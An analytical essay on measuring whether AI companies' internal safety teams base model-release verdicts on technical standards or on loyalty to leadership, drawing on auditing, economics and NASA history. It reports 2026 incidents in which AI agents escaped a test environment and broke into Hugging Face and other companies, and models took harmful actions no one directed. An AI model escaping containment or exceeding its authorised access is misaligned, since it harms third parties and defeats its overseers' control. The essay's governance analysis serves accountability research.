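# Measuring whether internal safety teams act on technical standards or on loyalty

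## Who tests a frontier AI model and who decides on its release

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They employ people to test each new model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, check the protections around it, and advise on whether the company may train it further, use it internally or release it. These employees make up the company's safety team, even if they work in different departments. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, by April 2025 OpenAI had divided testing among several teams and placed its governance under one committee, whose leadership rotates on one-year terms.

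The team's safety verdict is its stated conclusion on a model, such as "threshold not reached" or "safeguards sufficient". The team delivers it to its employer's leadership, meaning the chief executive and the other executives who can direct, promote or dismiss the testers. Risk officers in banks work under much the same arrangement.

Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks the company tests for, what results trigger action and who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts compared nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated their frameworks, and urged the other four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish full ones.

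### One model, from first test to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to follow a single model through it. It is version 2, published in April. In a companion document on legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was preparing another version, so some of the details may change.

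Before anyone tests a new model, OpenAI has already set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the risk of severe harm rises meaningfully. Severe harm means harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The thresholds cover three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research), each with two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, among other possibilities, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. A High model needs adequate protections before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's framework commits the company to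 halt further development until it has specified what adequate protections would be.

The safety team then runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed beforehand that suggests the model may have crossed the real threshold. To draw out everything the model can do, the testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order what it calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study, an assessment by an outside organisation, or red-teaming, in which experts attack the model as a real adversary would.

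The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence. According to the framework, the determination "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Judgment is useful here because a test can be badly built, and a mechanical rule would then give the wrong answer. But it is also the first point in the procedure where something besides the evidence could influence the decision.

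If the model has crossed the threshold, the next step is to assess the safeguards, the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm. A company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users, restrict who gets access, or watch and limit what the model itself does. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could come about, matches each with a safeguard, gives the evidence that the safeguard works, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, request further testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. Because the written standard includes some regard for the business, a mild recommendation is not in itself evidence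 that anyone pressured the group.

The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. An override is a decision by leadership or the board that departs from the safety team's verdict or recommendation. Who has the power to decide is not always this clear at other companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives.

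Finally, companies usually release a major model with a system card, a document that reports the tests, their results and the safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to disclosing the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasoning for the decision, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise.

### Those who run the risk, those who check it, those who audit the checking

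Every step above is an internal control, a procedure or device that a company sets up to prevent a failure or catch it in time. Other examples are a limit on who can copy a model and a rule that no model ships before a committee has read the test results. Companies in other industries have long had to decide who should operate such controls and who should check that they work, and most listed companies use a scheme called the Three Lines Model.

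Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains a scheme that divides risk management into three lines. The first line consists of the people who make and sell the product, and they are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line supports them with expertise, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, a team that takes no part in operations, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Outside auditors and supervisory authorities provide a further check.

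In an AI company, the researchers who train the model and the staff who sell it would form the first line, and the safety team most of the second. An internal auditor would check whether the team ran the tests that the framework requires, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the scores, and whether the minutes record any override as an override. The auditor would not retest the model's ability to break into computers. Real organisations do not fit this scheme neatly. A safety team that builds a safeguard and then decides whether it is sufficient is checking its own work, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence, consists of company leaders.

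Schuett argued that frontier developers lacked good risk governance and should adopt internal audit as an obvious first step. He conceded that audit slows things down, that it depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practice, and that senior management can capture it. If management does capture it, internal audit can have the same problem it is meant to detect.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates three things an auditor could examine: the model (whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can do), the systems around it (whether monitoring works in live use) and the governance (who can approve a release, and who can override an objection). Frontier companies already buy outside checks of their models from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test for dangerous abilities and deceptive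 behaviour. They also obtain security certificates. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that controls are effective, about governance or about whether a company complies with its own safety framework. They estimate that governance audits would cost the least of the three, interfere least with releases and stay valid longest. These estimates are judgements by people who favour audit, not measurements, but if they are roughly right, expense doesn't explain the gap well.

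### The incidents and pauses of 2026

For some years, this work was preparation for models that did not yet exist. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that its evaluations had found no model capable enough to pose severe risks. By December of that year, Gomez and colleagues reported that recent models had passed new thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that developers had tightened their protections in response. In the summer of 2026, AI agents did damage outside the companies that were testing them.

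In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself over an extended period.) OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked into other companies over the summer, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the first. Anthropic listed such behavior first among the risk factors in its stock-market prospectus. The prospectus says the company's models have misbehaved in the past, "including by taking harmful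 actions that no user or third party directed", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, and alleges that the company broke its own policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" and pointed to the technical report and the independent report that OpenAI had published.

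In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that after a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates the restart to 1 October. Early in October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. They called the stated grounds a pretext, which the company denies.

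The Hugging Face attack came from models still under development, which a release committee would not normally have reviewed yet. OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use, although OpenAI calls that standard aspirational for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with protections for each. Safety teams therefore have more judgments to make than they did in 2025, and some of these can stop a training run as well as a launch.

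### What a verdict can cost

Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing give some idea of the money involved. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at roughly $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Delaying a model would cost far less than that per day, since customers would keep paying for the existing ones, but it would put the company's rapid growth at risk. Revenue was about $11.6 billion just one quarter earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The same report says some investors value the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after it disclosed some of its finances. Anthropic also has around $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, which would remain even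 if a cautious verdict delayed a model.

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. If that pace still holds, an 11-day stop takes up a tenth of the time between releases. Safeguards take up resources even without a stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. ITHome notes that OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow releases.

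A permissive verdict can still hurt the company if it leads to a failure, as in the lawsuit, and a leadership that thinks far enough ahead may well want a strict safety team for purely commercial reasons. But caution hurts the company immediately, whereas the harm from a missed danger is uncertain, comes later and falls partly on strangers. That difference is enough to explain why leadership might want a permissive verdict, but it doesn't show whether safety teams provide one.

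### What anyone can see

A company's system card may report that its new model did not reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The team may have run hard tests on which the model fell well short, and would have reported the opposite had the scores been higher. Or the scores may have been close and the launch date fixed, and the committee may have used its holistic judgment to reach the conclusion everybody knew it had to reach. The sentence on the card would be the same in both cases. The Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks have no numerical threshold, in which case a reader cannot even compare the score with the rule.

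People inside the company can see somewhat more than outsiders. An OpenAI employee may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. A board committee can ask for the reports themselves, but if it has no internal audit team, it depends largely on the executives it oversees to tell it what happened.

ITPro reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) whose staff will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged the terms weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential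 material to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule matters here because conversations with staff are where one would expect to hear that a safety verdict had been decided by the launch date.

Everyone has only part of the evidence, and which part depends on their position. What could an outsider, a board or an employee observe that would show whether a safety team's verdicts are based on technical standards or on loyalty?

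## What acting on a technical standard means, and what counts as loyalty

A safety team's verdict can depend on the evidence about the model, E, and on what leadership would like the verdict to be, L. A technical standard is a criterion, settled before anyone knows the result, for what evidence justifies what decision. It amounts to a rule S that assigns a verdict to every possible body of evidence. A team acts on the standard if its verdict V satisfies

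V(E, L) = S(E), for every E and every L.

To act on a technical standard, a safety team must change its verdict only when the evidence changes, and in the way the standard requires, whatever leadership wants. Loyalty is the tendency of the verdict to follow what leadership wants while the evidence stays the same.

Suppose a model crosses a framework's cybersecurity threshold if it completes at least 10 of 20 simulated attacks, and a new model completes 12. A team that acts on the standard reports that the model has crossed the threshold, whether the launch is next week or not yet planned. A loyal team reports the same if no launch is planned, but if one is, it finds reasons to discount three of the completed attacks, which puts the model below the threshold.

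Real verdicts involve judgment, and the same team might decide a close case differently on another day. It is therefore better to treat loyalty as a matter of degree:

loyalty at E = P(team clears the model | E, leadership wants release) − P(team clears the model | E, leadership wants delay).

This measure is 0 for a team that ignores leadership's wishes and 1 for a team that simply obeys. Most teams presumably fall in between, with the largest values near the threshold, where neither verdict would look absurd.

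Leadership can also change a verdict legitimately. If the chief executive points out a bug in the test software, that is a technical argument and belongs to E. One check is to ask whether the same argument would have changed the verdict if an intern had made it.

A subtler problem with E is that the team partly decides how much evidence there is. Testers who want a low score can use weak settings, stop early, and apply the standard faithfully to the result. For the definition to work, E has to mean the evidence the standard requires the team to gather, not only the evidence it did gather. If leadership cuts the testing time from six weeks to one, a team that states this limit in its verdict is still acting on the standard.

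Accountants have long used a similar definition. NASBA (2010), the association of American state accountancy boards, cites Thomas Lee's description of independence as an attitude that keeps a person's conclusions from becoming "reliant on or subordinate to the influence and pressures of conflicting interests". *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a professional code that likewise forbids accountants to subordinate their judgment to others. E and L add something that observers can check, at least in principle, without knowing what anyone is thinking.

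### Why only conflicts can tell the two apart

An outsider usually sees a safety team's verdicts and has to infer what produced them. One simple hypothesis is that the team reports whatever the standard requires, and another is that it reports whatever leadership wants.

1. A verdict favours one hypothesis over the other only if it was more likely under that hypothesis.
2. When the standard requires the verdict that leadership wants, both hypotheses predict that verdict.
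3. So such verdicts leave the odds between the hypotheses where they were, however many of them there are.
4. When the standard requires one verdict and leadership wants another, the hypotheses predict different verdicts.
5. So among verdicts, only those given in a conflict can tell the two hypotheses apart.

| The standard requires | Leadership wants | A team on the standard reports | A loyal team reports |
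|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold not reached | Release | Not reached | Not reached |
| Threshold reached | Release | Reached | Not reached |
| Threshold not reached | Delay | Not reached | Reached |
| Threshold reached | Delay | Reached | Reached |

Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a team acts on the standard or on loyalty, then watches it clear twenty models that were all far below the threshold. The odds are still even, because either kind of team would have cleared them. Then a model crosses the threshold while leadership wants to release it. Allowing for mistakes, suppose a team acting on the standard would report the crossing 90% of the time and a loyal team 20% of the time. These percentages are made up, but similar ones would make the same point. If the team reports the crossing, the odds move to 4.5 to 1 in favour of the standard. If it clears the model, they move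 to 8 to 1 in favour of loyalty. A long record of smooth launches is therefore very weak evidence about which kind of team a company has.

The argument's weak point is that its two hypotheses are extremes. A more realistic team might follow the standard when the result is obvious and follow leadership when it is close. That team would pass every conflict case where the result is far from the threshold. The informative cases are those near the threshold, but they are also where it is hardest to say what the standard required.

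Conflicts may also be more common than the record shows. Leaders who expect a bad result can change the model or add safeguards before the formal assessment. This is often just good engineering, but an outsider then sees only a verdict that everyone wanted.

A message from an executive ordering a particular result would settle the question for that case. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, looked for such a document in hearings on auditors in 2000. The accounting industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues think the search was based on a misunderstanding of the problem, because an auditor who doesn't know he is biased has no reason to write an incriminating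 email.

### Loyalty to a person, to the business and to the mission

So far L has been a single wish, but a team can have at least three different objects of loyalty inside its own company.

Loyalty to a person, such as the chief executive, means following them even when this costs the company money. It should weaken or vanish when that person leaves. Loyalty to the company's commercial goals would survive that departure, and might even turn the team against an executive whose haste invites lawsuits. Loyalty to the stated mission is harder to recognise. If a company says it exists to make AI safe, an employee may conclude that it must stay ahead of less careful rivals, and then interpret a borderline score leniently. The same employee may later resist leadership if they believe it has abandoned the mission.

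At an ordinary launch all of these point towards release, so again only cases where they conflict can show which one is at work. This can happen when a new chief executive has different wishes from the last, or when an executive opposes a release that would clearly bring in revenue.

Some kinds of loyalty are legitimate. In 1984 Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous US Supreme Court that an auditor "owes ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders", and to the investing public, as Moore and colleagues recount. A safety team would owe the equivalent allegiance to the people a dangerous model could hurt. But auditors are supposed to show this allegiance by reporting accurately, so an auditor who invents losses to protect investors also violates the standard.

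### Incompetence, honest agreement and unconscious bias

If a team clears a model that had crossed the threshold, and leadership wanted the release, loyalty is one of several possible explanations.

Testers whose errors favor leadership may be incompetent rather than loyal. Auditing rules have long treated skill and impartiality as separate requirements. Under the PCAOB's *AU Section 220* (1972), an American standard since superseded, an auditor who lacks impartiality cannot produce dependable findings, however skilled he is. Random errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while errors made out of loyalty should favor leadership. In tests of dangerous capabilities, however, an incompetent tester mostly fails to draw out what a model can do, which tends to produce the low scores leadership usually wants. Assessments in which leadership had no preference can help separate the two explanations,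 because an incompetent team will underestimate those models as well.

A team can honestly agree with leadership without being loyal to it. Executives may want to release a model because early evidence suggests that it is safe, and the team may clear it for the same reason. Leadership's wishes (L) then depend on the evidence (E), so verdicts will closely match wishes even if the wishes never influence a verdict. This is why the definition of loyalty holds E constant. A harder case occurs when leadership has hired people who already share its view that the risks are small. Such a team might not change its verdict if leadership changed its mind, in which case it is not loyal in the defined sense, even though leadership got the verdicts it wanted through its choice of people.

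Unconscious bias is probably the most important of the alternatives, and Moore and colleagues call their theory of it moral seduction. They argue that deliberate corruption is the exception among professionals and that most do not notice how pressures gradually bias their conclusions. The psychological research they draw on suggests that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it, and examine contrary evidence more severely when they cannot ignore it. They are also readier to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, which is a worry for any committee that reviews reports drafted by others.

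The bias can also accumulate. In the paper's illustration, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second, he ignores a practice slightly beyond the limit, partly to justify his earlier decision. In the third, he endorses a clear violation in the hope that the client will correct it, and by the fourth, he and the client are hiding what they did in earlier years. A safety team that accepted a weak safeguard for the last model faces a similar difficulty with the next one, because being stricter would imply that its earlier decision was wrong.

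Deliberate loyalty and unconscious bias differ in what people privately believe. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied both public statements and private judgments, and found that affiliation with an interested party easily influenced judgments, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. The public and private judgments were consistent, which indicates that participants believed their own biased assessments.

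The definition in terms of E and L covers both cases, since in both the verdict changes with leadership's wish. The remedies differ, because the threat of punishment can deter someone who knowingly shades a report but has little effect on someone who thinks the report is accurate. Sincere assurances from the testers don't help either. Moore and colleagues quote an accounting representative who may well have been sincere when he told the SEC that he and his colleagues "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

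Researchers still dispute how strongly this applies to real professionals. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that professionals share the biases of laypeople, but they concede that there was only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits. The evidence on consulting fees was contested. Nelson, a critic, wanted more data before any reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, which may be right as policy but doesn't supply the missing data.

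### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence because nobody can observe a state of mind. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the international ethics code for accountants, calls auditors independent of mind, or independent in fact, if no influence compromises their judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed third party would regard them as independent. In terms of the definition, a team is independent in fact if V does not depend on L. It is independent in appearance if its situation gives an informed observer no good reason to think that V depends on L.

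IFAC lists five threats to independence, and all of them have counterparts in an AI company. Self-interest arises if a tester profits from a successful launch. Self-review arises if the team judges a safeguard it designed. Advocacy arises if the team has defended the company in public or in court, and familiarity arises if it has worked beside the developers for years. Intimidation arises if a tester is threatened with dismissal or something similar. The international rules treat some of these threats as impossible to fix, so they forbid auditors to hold any financial interest in a client. An employee of an AI company can never fully meet that condition, because the company whose model they judge pays their salary.

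Internal auditors, who are also employees, make a different distinction, between independence and objectivity. According to their professional institute, the Chartered IIA, independence is the audit function's freedom from conditions that could bias its work, while objectivity is a person's unbiased attitude. A company can write formal independence into its rules by protecting the team's budget or the appointment of its head, but it can only encourage objectivity.

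A team can have either kind without the other. It may report straight to the board and still give leadership the verdicts it wants, or report to the head of product and still give honest ones. Moore and colleagues complain that accounting reforms have mostly improved appearances. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, made companies change their lead audit partner every five years but let them keep the same audit firm.

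The appearance of independence still matters, because the public needs some reason to believe a verdict. But the methods for showing independence can be rather weak. *Updating Government Auditing Standards* reports that GAO, which audits the US federal government, asks its analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks. This may well reveal a financial conflict, but not a bias the analyst is unaware of. Cook (1950), in a talk on auditors' independence, recalled a Senate hearing at which an accountant said that his profession audited the companies' controllers. When Senator Barkley asked who audited the accountants, the man replied that their conscience did.

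A safety team also needs more than independence to be useful. *The complex relation between director independence and board effectiveness* makes this point about company directors, who must be able and willing to think critically as well as free from conflicts of interest. A fully independent safety team with poor tests would meet only half of the definition.

### Cases that strain the definition

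Suppose a cautious chief executive wants delay whenever there is doubt, and the safety team goes along. Its verdicts are strict, so an observer who counted refusals would rate it highly. By the definition it is still a loyal team, because V would change if L did. The company's caution therefore depends on one person's preferences and could end with a new chief executive or a bad quarter.

A team that always refuses has a loyalty of 0, because its verdict never changes with what leadership wants. But its verdict doesn't change with the evidence either, so the team doesn't meet the definition of acting on a technical standard. It would still have a perfect record on a test that included only dangerous models leadership wanted to release. A fair test therefore also includes models that the standard would allow. Such cases are also useful because leadership will learn to ignore a team that says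 "no" every time.

*Staff loyal to an outside movement.* Employees might belong to a political or intellectual movement that wants AI development to slow down or speed up. M stands for what the movement wants. If verdicts follow M when E is constant, the team isn't acting on the standard, even though it may constantly defy leadership and look brave. The remedy is again to find cases in which the standard and M support different verdicts. An accusation of loyalty to a movement is also convenient for an executive who dislikes a verdict. Membership shows a possible source of bias, but it doesn't show that the verdict departed from the evidence.

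A team can be entirely faithful to a standard that leadership wrote to be easy to pass. Its verdict is S(E), but leadership's wishes have already shaped S. The definition measures whether a team follows its standard, not whether the standard is good. A vague standard has much the same effect, because if it permits either verdict, it never conflicts with what leadership wants.

The last case has a historical parallel in accounting. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. According to Moore and colleagues, the big accounting firms lobbied against the limits and sharply increased their political contributions, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to retreat. Under the compromise, auditors could keep selling consulting as long as companies disclosed the fees. An auditor could then comply fully with the independence rule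 and still depend on the client for lucrative work. To check for the same problem at an AI company, one would want to know who wrote the thresholds, who can change them, and whether a model with known dangerous abilities would fail under them.

### Why leaders end up with agreeable subordinates

Economists have shown how a leader who wants the truth can still end up with a team that repeats the leader's own opinion.

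The classic model is in Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). *Why Yes Men*, a post on Overcoming Bias, explains it as follows. A boss needs to know some quantity X. An employee can work to estimate X, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate is. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, B. If nobody ever finds out the true value of X, the boss can only judge the employee's work by comparing his report with B, so she pays him more the closer his report is to B.

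Suppose the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the employee's report and B, the boss's noisy estimate of X. The employee then does best to report his expectation of B, given everything he knows. If he knows only his own measurement, this causes no harm, because his best guess about B is also his best guess about X. But suppose his tests suggest that a model succeeds in 60% of attacks, and he hears that the boss expects about 40%. His best guess about B, and therefore his report, now lies between the two. He also has a reason to spend time finding out what the boss thinks instead of improving the tests.

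Prendergast concluded that firms may give up incentive pay altogether to keep their workers honest, and that the desire to conform is likely to lead to more centralised decisions. Prendergast's model fits safety testing well. If a company releases an AI model and no disaster follows, the team may have been right that the risk was low, or everyone may have been lucky. Because leadership can't compare the team's report with the true risk, it is likely to judge the report against its own impression. A written standard helps because it gives both sides something else to compare the report with.

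*Why Yes Men* also raises an objection to the model. A boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment, but real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own who will judge them by whether their subordinates agree. Even a chief executive has to impress investors. In an AI company, an announced launch date reveals leadership's opinion before testing has finished.

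The result is not inevitable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed in a model that an optimally designed contract can make an employee both work hard and report truthfully. That does not mean companies use such contracts, and other incentives can discourage truthful reporting. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins found that competition among employees can make them agree too much with preconceived notions. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, offer a reason to tolerate rigid procedures. Firms may adopt bureaucratic rules for rewards, even though these look inefficient afterwards, because supervisors' decisions are hard to monitor directly.

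An adviser may distort a recommendation even when he and the leader want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a leader who may reject them all. He shares her preferences except that he gives no weight to what she gains by rejecting everything. When that gain is moderate, he leans towards the project that looks better to her, even if both would be better off with another. Similarly, a safety team might think a slow, costly safeguard is best but recommend a cheaper one for fear that leadership would otherwise adopt none. The team's recommendation would then follow L even though nobody was acting out of loyalty to a person.

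In other models, the leader fears the subordinate. In Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers*, a ruler appoints a chief minister. A competent minister serves the ruler better, but he is also better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, which makes him more dangerous. A weak ruler may therefore prefer a mediocre minister who will not betray him. Gehlbach, a political scientist, calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. The subordinate's prospects under another leader therefore matter.

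The comparison between a chief executive and a dictator is limited, since safety testers do not stage coups. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the model's two authors, calls the original a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work and is often impractical for precise forecasts. The comparison is still useful in one respect. A very good tester can explain to a board, a court or a newspaper exactly why a release was dangerous, and can easily find work elsewhere. A leader who fears this may choose someone less able. If so, incompetence and loyalty will tend to occur together, and an outsider who finds a team of weak testers cannot rule out that leadership chose them for their loyalty.

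### The case for loyalty

A safety team that leadership distrusts may learn about a new model late, miss meetings about its problems, and receive only the data it knows to ask for. Leaders tell more to people they trust not to embarrass them. A trusted team may therefore have better evidence, and researchers have studied other industries to see whether closeness also brings influence. Moore and colleagues report a similar defence of auditors, that a firm with deep consulting ties to a client may be better equipped to handle the client's complicated accounts. In terms of the definition, closeness could improve E while making V more sensitive to L. Closeness would benefit a company overall if the better evidence prevented more errors than the added bias caused.

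A chief executive is also responsible for the whole company, including its finances, its legal duties and its employees' jobs, while a safety team answers only for its assessment of certain risks. It is therefore reasonable to let the chief executive make the final decision and to expect the staff to carry it out.

A team can be loyal in carrying out a decision and still give honest advice about it. For example, it can report that a model has crossed the threshold, be overruled by leadership, and then help release the model as safely as possible. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal Professional Standards Group that was meant to hold its auditors to high standards. Moore and colleagues recount that the firm's most senior people overruled the group's recommendations on the Enron account. Anyone who looked only at Andersen's published audit opinions would have blamed the wrong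 people.

The defence based on trust is harder to assess, because closeness has drawbacks as well as benefits. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which auditors became less independent and made worse decisions the longer they worked with a client. They also accept that eliminating all conflicts of interest would be prohibitively expensive. A safety team that never spoke to the developers would be free of their influence, but it would miss much of what they know about the model.

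## Reporting lines and the power to overrule

Some of the written rules that give a safety team its formal independence are public. These rules affect what happens to a tester who reports two weeks before a launch that the model has crossed a threshold.

The most direct question is who can appoint and remove the team's head. If the chief executive can replace the head at will, every unwelcome verdict puts the head's job at risk. A long fixed term reduces that risk, as does a rule that only the board can dismiss the head, and only for stated reasons. A short renewable term protects the head much less, because the head soon needs leadership's approval again.

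Reporting lines determine who hears bad news and who can hold it back. A safety team's head who reports only to the product executive can't get a warning to the board unless that executive passes it on.

The team's power can range from vetoing a decision to only advising on it. Under an intermediate rule, the team's objection sends the decision up to the board.

A leader who can't change a safety team's verdict can still cut the staff, computing power or time the team needs to reach one. Control of the budget therefore affects the evidence (E) before the team records its verdict (V).

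Finally, a company can record each override with its reasons and send the record to the board, so that a chief executive who overrules the team has to defend the decision. The record is also useful as data, but a record with no overrides is hard to interpret. Leadership may have agreed with every verdict, or the team may have learned which verdicts leadership would reject and stopped giving them.

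Whether such rules prevent failures is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

### Why the Columbia investigators wanted a separate budget

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the wing, but the mission's managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board found that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

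NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources, so the programme's managers could influence how many safety engineers there were and what they could analyse. In meetings, the safety staff could accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who had far more data. This arrangement could lead them to agree with the programme even if no manager threatened them.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). It wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. NASA then set up such an authority under its chief engineer.

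Suppose NASA had adopted everything except the separate funding. A programme manager who was behind schedule and had been refused a waiver couldn't reverse the decision, but he could pay for fewer of the authority's engineers the next year. The authority would then examine less, find fewer problems and refuse fewer waivers, even though it kept its formal power to refuse them.

Safety testing at an AI company can run into the same problem, because it uses computing power that could otherwise go to training models or serving customers.

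It is hard to say how much the reform achieved. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, after losing two crews in its first 113 flights. At that earlier rate, there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights even without the reform. The case for separate funding therefore rests mainly on the mechanism the investigators described, not on NASA's later record.

### A risk index for 72 banks

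A single agency can't provide much statistical evidence. Large American banks offer more, because many have similar departments and they all went through the same financial crisis. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli built a Risk Management Index for 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007. The index covers 1994 to 2009 and is based largely on the banks' public filings.

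It combines six variables. Four of them concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the whole bank:

- whether the bank has one
- whether this person is an executive officer
- whether they are among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compares with the chief executive's

The other two concern whether the board committee that oversees risk includes an independent director with finance experience and whether it meets more often than the average committee of its kind.

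Pay can help measure a risk manager's independence. A salary near the top of the company is a more costly sign that the person matters than a title, which a bank can give out for free. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a related finding by Keys and colleagues (2009), who measured the risk manager's share of the total pay of a lender's five highest-paid executives. Where that share was larger, fewer of the mortgages the lender issued defaulted.

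The index is the first principal component of the six variables. In symbols,

RMI = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆,

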